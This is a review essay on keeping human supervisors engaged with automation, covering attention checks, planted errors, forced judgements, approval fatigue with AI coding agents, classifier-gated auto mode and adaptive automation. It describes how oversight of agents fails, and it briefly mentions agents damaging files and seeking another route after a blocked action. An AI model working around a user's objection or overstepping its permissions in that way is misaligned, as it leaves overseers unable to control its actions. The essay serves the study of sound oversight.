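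In a 2018 test-track experiment by Trent Victor and others, drivers supervised a car that drove itself reliably for about half an hour. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large bag in the road, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently expecting the car to respond.

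This experiment is the clearest evidence that a supervisor can comply fully with an attention check and still fail at the task the check is meant to protect. A better camera would not have helped the 21 drivers who crashed. The experiment used a single surprise after a short drive, so the proportion who crash on real roads could be quite different, but the same failure could occur with any check that tests only hands and eyes.

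A check could instead require an answer that only an attentive supervisor would know. TRL's *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* describes a railway simulator trial in which ten drivers each made one ordinary journey and one during which an experimenter asked them questions about the task at fixed intervals. The questions were meant to raise the drivers' workload during an undemanding journey, and the researchers measured the drivers' speed, responses and physical state.

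Task-related questions are harder to answer by reflex than a pedal is to press, particularly if they come at irregular times and concern something the driver has just passed. But answering them takes the driver's attention off the track, and a driver who knows what the last signal showed may still not realise that the brakes are failing. To find out whether the questions help, researchers could give one group the questions, another a pedal and a third no check, then present all three with the same unexpected hazard after several hours of uneventful driving.

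## Planted errors and forced judgements in the review of AI output

An organisation can more easily test whether a supervisor would notice a real fault when the job is to review a stream of items, such as X-ray images, AI-written code or an AI agent's requests to run commands. It can slip a known fault, called a planted error, into the stream and see whether the reviewer catches it. It can also force a judgement, for example by making reviewers give their own answer before they see the machine's. Both remedies are meant for work in which nearly everything the reviewer sees is fine.

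### Why people miss rare targets

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When Jeremy Wolfe and others reduced the share of items containing a target from 50% to 1% in 2005, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2026).

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers demanded much more evidence before reporting one (*g* = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may overstate the shift. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

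Demanding more evidence is partly reasonable, since a doubtful shape is less likely to be a bomb when bombs are rare. It becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Making people search more carefully has mostly failed. Forcing them to wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did an eye tracker that showed which parts of the display they had not looked at.

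Feedback can make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every item whether they had been right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. A review tool that congratulated people on each correct approval might lead them to stop looking for errors.

### Threat image projection

Because airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, many airports show them fictional ones. In threat image projection, software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's real bag. When the screener reports the threat, a message reveals that it was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the system shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise lack and scores them by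 the share of fictional threats they catch. At many airports, EU rules bar screeners whose scores are too low from working until they retrain and pass a test.

Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 of them to rate 600 of the images and, based on their ratings, estimated that 34% of projections looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places where no attacker would leave them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags.

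Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but the two figures come from different tests and cannot be compared directly. The score is more useful for ranking screeners, because those who do well on it also tend to do well on a certification test. Even a ranking needs many planted threats, because a screener who catches 15 out of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

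Organisations that review AI output can avoid some of the realism problem. An airport could prepare complete images of bags with threats inside and check them in advance, but a screener who can see the real bag would notice that the image doesn't match. Someone reviewing an AI-written report has no physical object to compare it with, so the organisation can prepare and check the whole report in advance. It must also stop any planted error the reviewer misses from reaching a customer or a live system.

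### Whether added targets help

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets with students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. In the first experiment, a T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. In one block, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either scattered among the others or grouped together. The 102 students found more of the ordinary targets with the extra trials, and the two arrangements worked about equally well.

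In the next experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When the researchers planted only one of the letters, the students became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment, with 32 students, helped to explain this. Students found 76% of the ordinary targets when the researchers also planted some, and 68% when they didn't. They looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but did not inspect more shapes overall. They had learned to look for the planted targets, which helped them find the ordinary ones only because the two looked the same.

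This is a serious limit for AI review. If an organisation plants invented citations, reviewers may get better at finding those but not flawed arguments. Planting a wide range of errors would help, and an earlier experiment by Wolfe and others found a benefit even though the planted guns and knives differed from those in the real trials. But an organisation can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

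The proportion of planted trials was also large. In Becker's first experiment, scattered planted trials made up a sixth of the block and raised the overall share of targets from 10% to 25%. To match that proportion, someone who reviews 1,000 AI outputs would have to review 200 extra faulty ones. Smaller proportions may work, but these experiments did not test them.

Planting more targets can also increase false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but their students were searching for a T, which is easy to recognize when looked at directly. Planting more errors in plausible AI-written text would probably lead reviewers to raise more needless objections. In some jobs, a second reviewer may be a better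 use of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Even if planted errors don't improve attention, they directly measure whether a reviewer is missing errors, and a miss could trigger a break or a change of task.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who see a machine's answer first tend to anchor on it. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think about the problem before they can accept the answer. Zana Buçinca and others tested several in an early experiment, published in 2021. In one design, participants made a decision and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of the AI's wrong answers, compared with simply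 showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a trial with 214 people, who did writing tasks with an AI system that first produced a plan for them to review. The "Assumptions" version reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load, but participants thought the "WhatIf" version was more helpful. A company that chooses its review screen based on users' preferences may therefore choose one that reduces overreliance less.

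Neither experiment followed people through months of daily review. Train drivers learned to operate a safety pedal while lightly asleep, and reviewers could likewise learn to type a token answer and wait for the machine's. Requiring a specific answer, and sometimes comparing it with the final decision, would make this harder.

Independent judgement also takes time. If checking an AI's answer takes two minutes and working one out unaided takes ten, requiring both for every item would make the job six times as long, while requiring both for one item in twenty would add only 25%. The sampled items would also give reviewers some unaided practice, and each disagreement would show that the person or the AI had made a mistake.

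Before looking at the AI's version, a developer could write down which files the task should change and whether it should delete anything, though it makes little sense to ask them to write the whole program first. If the agent then asks to change something else, the mismatch is easy to see.

### Approval fatigue

AI coding agents write software and also take actions such as running commands, installing programs and deleting files. Many ask for permission as they go, which is management by consent repeated dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests. It describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

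A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want something different.

Anthropic got better evidence from what was effectively a planted-error test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

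An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. People caught only six that it allowed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous commands by reflex, but the exact figures may not apply to ordinary work. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Those who had already seen 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic ran the study on its own product while deciding whether to make the classifier the default.

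Independent studies also suggest that approval is often superficial. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said this. Code review cannot replace reviewing the actions themselves, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

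Knowing of a security or privacy problem with agents did not seem to make developers review their actions more closely. Seventy percent of developers who knew of such a problem often approved some agent actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot show cause and effect.

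*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make the consequences clear. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. More attention would not always be enough, because some requests give even a careful reader too little information. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they don't show how often approval fails.

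Companies should be cautious about treating approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

### Fewer approvals as a new division of work

Anthropic's remedy changes who checks each action. In auto mode, which it launched in March 2026 and made the default on several plans that August, the work divides as follows:

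- The agent can read files and search without a check.
- It can edit files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those edits later.
- A classifier checks most other actions, including commands and access to the internet.
- If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user.
- After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

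Under this new function allocation, the user no longer approves routine actions but still sets the goal, reviews the code and handles cases that the machine cannot settle. It is also a simple form of adaptive automation, triggered when the number of blocked actions reaches three or twenty.

Choosing carefully which actions need human approval could also reduce the prevalence effect, without planted errors. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a classifier with those error rates would flag about 0.8 dangerous actions and 4 harmless ones in every 1,000. About 17% of the actions flagged for review would then be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all actions.

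Auto mode doesn't fully work this way, because the agent usually responds to a block by itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, which is a problem if the user objected to the aim and not just the method. The out-of-the-loop problem also returns when the user does have to step in, because they may have stopped following the session an hour ago.

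The earlier test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to the modes, and another AI model graded the harm. Anthropic's engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and the company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

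Users can also reduce requests by writing standing rules, but these can be too broad. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands automatically, and many of the rules allowed almost anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites earlier findings that a permission granted in advance may not fit a later situation.

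In Wu's survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. Only 20% recorded or audited what their agents did. If people hand routine approvals to a classifier, somebody has to audit it, or people will become complacent about the classifier instead of the agent. The auditor could plant errors here too, by feeding the classifier dangerous actions that its developers have not seen.

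### An inventory of proposals

Mitchell and colleagues collected proposals for supporting people who oversee AI agents and sorted the proposals into six groups. Their paper is a position paper, so a proposal's inclusion is not evidence that it works.

| Group | Main proposals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Decide before seeing the AI's answer; choose whether to see it; answer probing questions; verify before a consequential step | Short experiments on forced judgements show less overreliance |
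| Decision design | Limit what the agent may do alone; review related actions together; automate routine checks | Anthropic tested automatic checks on its own product; the paper gives no results for the rest |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track review time, disagreement and requests for evidence; plant errors; audit past decisions | Planted targets help in visual search if they resemble the real ones; tracking requests for evidence is a new proposal |
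| Training and exercises | Practise without AI; learn to evaluate output and notice one's own fatigue | Mixed for unaided practice; earlier research found that training did not prevent automation bias |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks; rotate tasks; share long jobs between people | The paper gives no results |
| Role design | Choose competent reviewers; separate them from those who benefit from approval; reward scrutiny | The paper gives no results |

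Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. This idea is new and untested, but it addresses a real risk. Companies may train agents on users' approvals, and a tired user may approve whatever reads smoothly. Training would then reward plans that discourage scrutiny. Planted errors could help, because a company could give less weight to approvals from sessions in which the user missed one.

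According to the paper, monitoring reviewers has drawbacks. An employer could use the data to judge staff, and reviewers could learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing carefully. If a company tracks how long reviewers spend on each approval, they can leave the window open while they do something else. Checks that use planted errors are harder to cheat, though reviewers may warn one another about the errors.

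### The oversight duty in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Most coding agents probably fall outside the duty, unless a company uses them for a high-risk purpose.

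Wilson and colleagues argue that the legal meaning of effective oversight is not yet clear. They also note that some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything.

The share of realistic planted errors that reviewers catch, measured both at the start of a shift and late in it, would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a company's description of its approval screen and training course. A company could describe both without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors.

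## Why adaptive automation is rarely deployed

Few organisations use adaptive automation, despite decades of research, though many use alarms, attention checks and approval prompts every day. The systems that do reallocate work automatically mostly respond to an obvious event, such as a reactor shutdown, and hardly any respond to how the operator is coping.

### The deployment record

In 2020 O'Hara and Higgins found few adaptive systems in real use in any industry. Their nuclear examples were General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, NuScale's unfinished design and a prototype from the French utility EDF. They describe all three as commanded by the operator, which would make them adaptable rather than adaptive, but two were also designed to change automatically after a reactor trip. General Electric's system returns to manual control, and NuScale's would silence the tripped unit's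 alarms and rearrange a large overview display. None of these changes depends on whether the operator is alert, overloaded or bored.

Systems that measure the operator have mostly stayed in the laboratory. Of the 75 studies of workload monitoring that Das and colleagues reviewed in 2025, seven tested a working closed-loop system with people and 64 only proposed one. The true number of tests is somewhat higher, since the seven exclude a 2019 experiment with professional air traffic controllers, perhaps because it used vigilance rather than workload as the trigger.

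In aviation, too, current systems often rely on automation that the pilot selects, according to *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), which treats adaptive automation as a goal for future aircraft. *Flight Test Results for a New Mission-Adaptive Autonomy System* (2016) describes a U.S. Army research helicopter that could avoid obstacles and find safe landing areas, but the pilot selected these functions even though the system was called adaptive.

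Bernabei and Costantino (2024) seem to disagree that adaptive automation is rarely deployed. In their review, *Adaptive Automation: status of research and future challenge*, they found few concrete applications in manufacturing but call the approach established in aviation and the car industry. However, they also use "adaptive automation" for adaptable systems. Taylor classes an ordinary autopilot as adaptable because pilots can change how much it does, while Vogl and colleagues class it as static because its level of automation stays the same unless the pilot intervenes. Claims about how widely industry uses adaptive automation therefore depend partly on how the term is defined.

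At least two newer products fit the strict definition. Claude Code's auto mode returns decisions to the user after a set number of blocked actions. Some cars that can drive themselves in motorway traffic prompt the driver to take over when their sensors cannot confirm that the driver is available.

### How far the main projects got

The U.S. Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million programme for a future attack helicopter, got as far as flight tests. Its software tried to work out what the crew was doing and adjusted the cockpit displays to match. For example, if an unexpected threat appeared on the way to a target, the software could replace route markings on the map with the threat's position and range. The design also allowed it to move tasks between the pilot, the copilot and the automation, choosing among arrangements the pilots had approved beforehand.

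Miller and Hannen (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, report a simulator trial with eight pilots in crews of two. Each crew flew full missions on the same advanced equipment, with and without the associate. Workload ratings averaged 46 with the associate and 57 without it. The pilots could switch off any of its display functions, but all eight left them on, although they occasionally had to correct them. The trial left out task allocation for lack of time and money, so it tested a cockpit that rearranged its displays but did not test whether pilots would accept a computer that changed who did what.

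The associate later flew in a modified Apache Longbow, and its first flight lasted about two hours, according to Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate completes first flight in Apache Longbow*. Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* reports that after the sixth and final year of the contract, the Army and Boeing passed the results of this research for helicopter crews to Boeing's programme for an unmanned combat aircraft.

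DARPA, the U.S. military's advanced research agency, ran its Augmented Cognition programme in the early 2000s to make computers respond to their users' mental state. The programme produced the Communications Scheduler, a wearable system for foot soldiers that used brain and heart sensors to decide when to hold back less important messages. Michael Dorneich and others reported in 2012 that, in an outdoor test, holding messages back improved overloaded users' performance on their main task but made them less aware of their other tasks. The system worked outside the laboratory, but it remained a prototype, and it treated overload rather than boredom.

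Aricò and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested adaptive automation with twelve student air traffic controllers in Toulouse. When a student's EEG indicated high workload, the radar display showed only critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft that was calling, made collision warnings more noticeable and hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector. These changes came on mostly in the busy part of each 15-minute scenario and lowered workload, but they gave an underloaded controller nothing extra to do.

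Researchers from the same Rome laboratories then tried the reverse. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, gave 14 professional Italian controllers a simulated airspace in which software planned the arrivals and sent aircraft their instructions, while the controllers watched for rare conflicts. In one scenario the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, the system lowered the level when EEG and eye tracking indicated that the controller's vigilance had fallen, which returned some of the work to the controller. Vigilance declined under constant high automation, and the adaptive version counteracted the decline.

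This experiment is unusually relevant to supervisory disengagement because it gave work back to professional controllers when they were idle. But it used EEG and eye tracking both to trigger the changes and to help measure their success. Performance and the controllers' own ratings also favoured the adaptive version, which makes the result more convincing. However, no comparison group received the same extra work on a timer.

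EDF's prototype, FITNESS, ran on a plant simulator and was meant for the company's next generation of reactors. Operators could choose as they worked which steps of a procedure the computer carried out, because the designers thought a fixed level of automation would suit some situations badly. EDF's designer wanted operators to manage the plant's goals and leave to the computer any task in which a person added no demonstrated value. That principle keeps operators thinking about the plant as a whole but would not maintain their manual skills. O'Hara and Higgins found no published evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether FITNESS performed poorly or EDF just chose something else.

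The accounts of these projects that give reasons for unfinished work mention time, money and the end of a contract, but not a regulator's refusal or a lawsuit. Obstacles such as certification and liability may therefore better explain why companies don't start such projects than why these ones stopped.

### Sensors and thresholds in a working control room

The Toulouse experiment shows how much work a physiological trigger takes, even in a simulator. Each student wore nine wet electrodes on the scalp and first worked through an easy and a hard three-minute scenario so that the software could learn what their brain activity looked like under low and high workload. Blinking affects the same frequencies as mental effort, so the software had to subtract the effect of blinks. It also discarded stretches of signal distorted by movement or speech. Air traffic controllers talk and move as part of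 the job, probably most when they are busy, so the system could lose its signal when it is needed.

A trigger may also need to detect what the operator is doing, because help with the wrong task is a distraction. In 2014 Imants and de Greef tested whether eye movements could show both the current task and the workload of people in a simulated air traffic task. Some measures identified the task and others responded to workload, but no single measure did both. Combining sensors would help, but each extra sensor can also fail during a shift.

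Choosing the threshold is a separate problem. In Toulouse it came from the calibration scenarios, so it marked workload that was high for that student on that day. An air traffic authority would want to know when the student would start to miss conflicts, which the threshold did not show. O'Hara and Higgins found little research on how to choose thresholds, apart from warnings about rapid switching when a measurement hovers around the threshold.

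Finding a threshold based on danger would take a lot of data. Suppose operators miss 10% of automation failures above a certain engagement score and 20% below it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 staged failures on each side of that score. Real failures are too rare to use instead, and one crew can face only a few staged failures before it starts to expect them, so the study would need many crews.

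### Changes that nobody requested

Operators already lose track of what their automation is doing, and adaptive systems could make this worse. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a sea wall while landing at San Francisco, and three people died. The pilot had unintentionally put the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer controlled speed, and the crew did not realise this until the aircraft was too slow. An adaptive system could also change modes because a pilot's attention had drifted, and the pilot, having pressed nothing, would have even less reason to check the display.

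In a 2013 laboratory study, Li and others had students move a simulated robot arm with automated help that could change when the student asked, when performance dropped, or in either case. Combining the two triggers produced the best performance and the lowest workload. But of the two, students preferred giving the command themselves. They felt more in control that way, and the automatic changes had sometimes confused them.

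Operators may therefore reject the design that would help them most, and professionals who value their skills have more reason than students to object. Experienced pilots tend to prefer automation that waits for their consent. But operators do not reject every change a machine starts. The helicopter pilots left all of the associate's functions turned on and rated it as almost always predictable. The associate changed only what they saw, however, and operators may be less tolerant of a machine that changes what they have to do.

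### Certification

A regulator that approves a fixed system has to be satisfied that it is safe in each foreseeable condition. An adaptive system also has to be safe while it changes settings. Suppose a plant has five automation settings, which allows 20 changes from one setting to another. If the designer tests each change in ten plant conditions, and with an operator who is rested, busy or drowsy, there are 600 cases, compared with 30 for a single fixed setting. An operator-selected system has the same 20 changes, but the operator who requests a change is awake and expecting it.

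American certification rules for large airliners require the behaviour of cockpit equipment to be "predictable and unambiguous" where it matters to the crew. Equipment that behaves differently when a pilot's brain activity changes would have difficulty meeting that standard, since pilots cannot observe their own brain activity. When the controller was overloaded, the Toulouse display hid aircraft that seemed irrelevant. A regulator would need to be sure that it would never hide an aircraft that then turned into the sector, when the controller was least able to remember it.

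According to O'Hara and Higgins, existing guidance for nuclear regulators does not specify how many configurations an operator can keep track of, how a designer should set thresholds or how long each configuration should last. They think a safety case might help. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It would let a designer justify a threshold without a general standard, but the regulator would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough. General Electric avoided the hardest part of the problem because its automation cannot operate safety systems. If one needs a change, the computer prompts the operator to make it.

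Car regulation suggests that certification is possible, though difficult. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their own lane while the driver does something else. Under it, the driver counts as available only if the car has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise the car warns the driver and, if that fails, signals them to take over. It keeps driving in the meantime and stops if the driver doesn't respond. Mercedes-Benz obtained approval under this regulation in 2021.

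These rules work because the car makes only one kind of request, the driver can learn in advance when it will come, and a car that stops in its lane is usually safer than one with nobody in control. A chemical plant halfway through a start-up may have no equivalent safe state.

### Liability

If a machine hands over control at a bad moment and an accident follows, a court may have to decide whether the operator, the employer or the manufacturer was at fault. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles part of this question for cars by protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an approved car drives itself. The protection ends a set period after the car signals them to take over.

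Control rooms and cockpits have no such agreed period for a handover triggered by the operator's mental state. A physiological trigger also creates a record that a lawyer could use against the manufacturer. If the system returned a task just before an accident, its log might show that it had detected the operator's drowsiness and handed over anyway. If it kept the task, the log might show that it had left a bored operator idle for hours. Fixed automation does not make this choice and keeps no such log, so a cautious company has a reason to prefer it even if the adaptive system would cause fewer accidents.

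If an adaptive system's measurements showed that an operator was unfit to work, the employer would also find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

### Work that employers would have to pay for

Companies usually automate to save labour, and a system that returns work to people reduces that saving. O'Hara and Higgins quote a 2012 estimate that labour accounts for well over half of a nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs. Designers of small reactors want to reduce this share, mainly through automation.

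NuScale's plan for six operators to run up to twelve reactors shows how adaptive automation could strain staffing. If each reactor returned ten minutes of manual work an hour to the crew, and each task needed one person, the crew would have 120 minutes of extra work every hour, or 20 minutes each, which is a third of their time. They might manage that on a quiet night, when the manual work would also help them most. But if a reactor tripped, some of them would be in the middle of manual tasks on other units, so the company might need the larger crew that automation was supposed to make unnecessary.

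Bernabei and Costantino describe a common way of dividing work, called economic allocation, in which a company gives a person a task only when automating it would cost more. A company that follows this rule has no reason to return a task to a person when a machine already does it well. The extra work would help the supervisor cope better with a rare failure, but a plant may run for years without such a failure. Companies pay for practice where regulators require it, as with pilots' simulator sessions, but no rule described in the NRC review requires them to pay for a system that returns tasks to people during a normal shift.

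### What did reach service

General Electric's reactor design lets operators choose among three levels of automation for normal operations. At the manual level, the operator decides and acts without help from the system. At the semi-automated level, the computer monitors the plant and the operator's actions and gives guidance, but does not operate the controls. At the automatic level, the computer carries out the actions itself. The first plants of this type began commercial operation in Japan in 1996.

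The middle level could help keep operators involved, since they do the work while the computer checks it, but a disengaged crew might never select it. The system's only automatic change is the return to manual control after an abnormal event.

In 2014, the U.S. Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with automatic ground-collision avoidance, which takes control without the pilot's approval. The computer continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness during hard turns.

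Its trigger depends on the flight path, which avoids most of the difficulties of measuring a person. The path is equally dangerous whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target, so the computer does not have to work out which has happened. Its designers also put staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing every crash, so it waits until an attentive pilot would already have pulled up. Needless interventions are therefore rare, and pilots have less reason to switch it off.

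Both systems use triggers that an engineer can define and a crew can understand, namely a command, a reactor trip or a collision course. They do little to keep a supervisor engaged. The fighter's system prevents a crash when the pilot has stopped flying the aircraft, but does nothing to keep the pilot attentive beforehand.

### Students and simplified tasks

Most of the favourable experiments tested students with little training, using simplified versions of real systems, so the results may overstate or understate the benefit to professionals. Students have few ways of coping when an unfamiliar task gets busy, so an aid that appears at the right moment may help them a great deal. Experienced controllers can postpone minor jobs, spot trouble early and ask a colleague for help, which leaves less for the aid to improve. But they may also have become more complacent, so a system that returns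 work to them could help them more than it helps students.

Short experiments also leave out what operators learn over months. German train drivers learned to work a vigilance pedal while half asleep, and reactor operators could learn what makes a system hand tasks back and avoid doing it. The experimental tasks also limit the findings, because tracking a marker is much easier to take over than running a chemical process.

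The helicopter trial, the Italian experiment and the 2025 virtual-cockpit study tested 30 professionals in total, and only the Italian experiment returned work to people who were supervising. These studies tested too few people, for too little time with each system, for an airline or a power company to base a purchase on them.

### Immature or unnecessary?

Adaptive automation may be rarely deployed because the technology is not ready. In 1996 Byrne and Parasuraman wrote that physiological triggers "may require years of effort and considerable maturation in technology". Aricò and colleagues quoted them twenty years later and thought the technology was nearly mature enough. Ten years after that, most such systems are still in simulators. But researchers have tested few complete loops in that time, so slow progress is weak evidence that the idea cannot work.

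Some results suggest that better triggers would be worth having. In 2010 Ting and others had graduate students manage a simulated cabin-air system while the automation adjusted its share of the work according to their heart and brain signals. The students performed better and felt less strain than with automation triggered by errors. Saghafian, Thordarson Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 articles and concluded more cautiously that adaptive automation could improve performance, depending on context and design.

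The other explanation is that simpler designs already provide most of the benefit. This explanation is persuasive for emergencies and overload. A collision course is a better trigger than a pilot's brain activity, and an operator who can select more automation with one button may not need a computer to predict when to offer it. For boredom, the best-known engine-monitoring experiment found that a manual period at a set time worked about as well as one based on the operator's performance, but a later attempt to replicate the benefit failed.

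But the simple designs now in service are not evidence that a simple design is enough to keep an idle supervisor engaged, because they hardly ever return work to one. A timer or a work schedule could return work without an engagement sensor, but companies have been slow to adopt those too, which suggests that immature sensors are only part of the explanation. A perfect engagement sensor would remove most false handovers, but the employer would still have to pay people to do work the machine could do.
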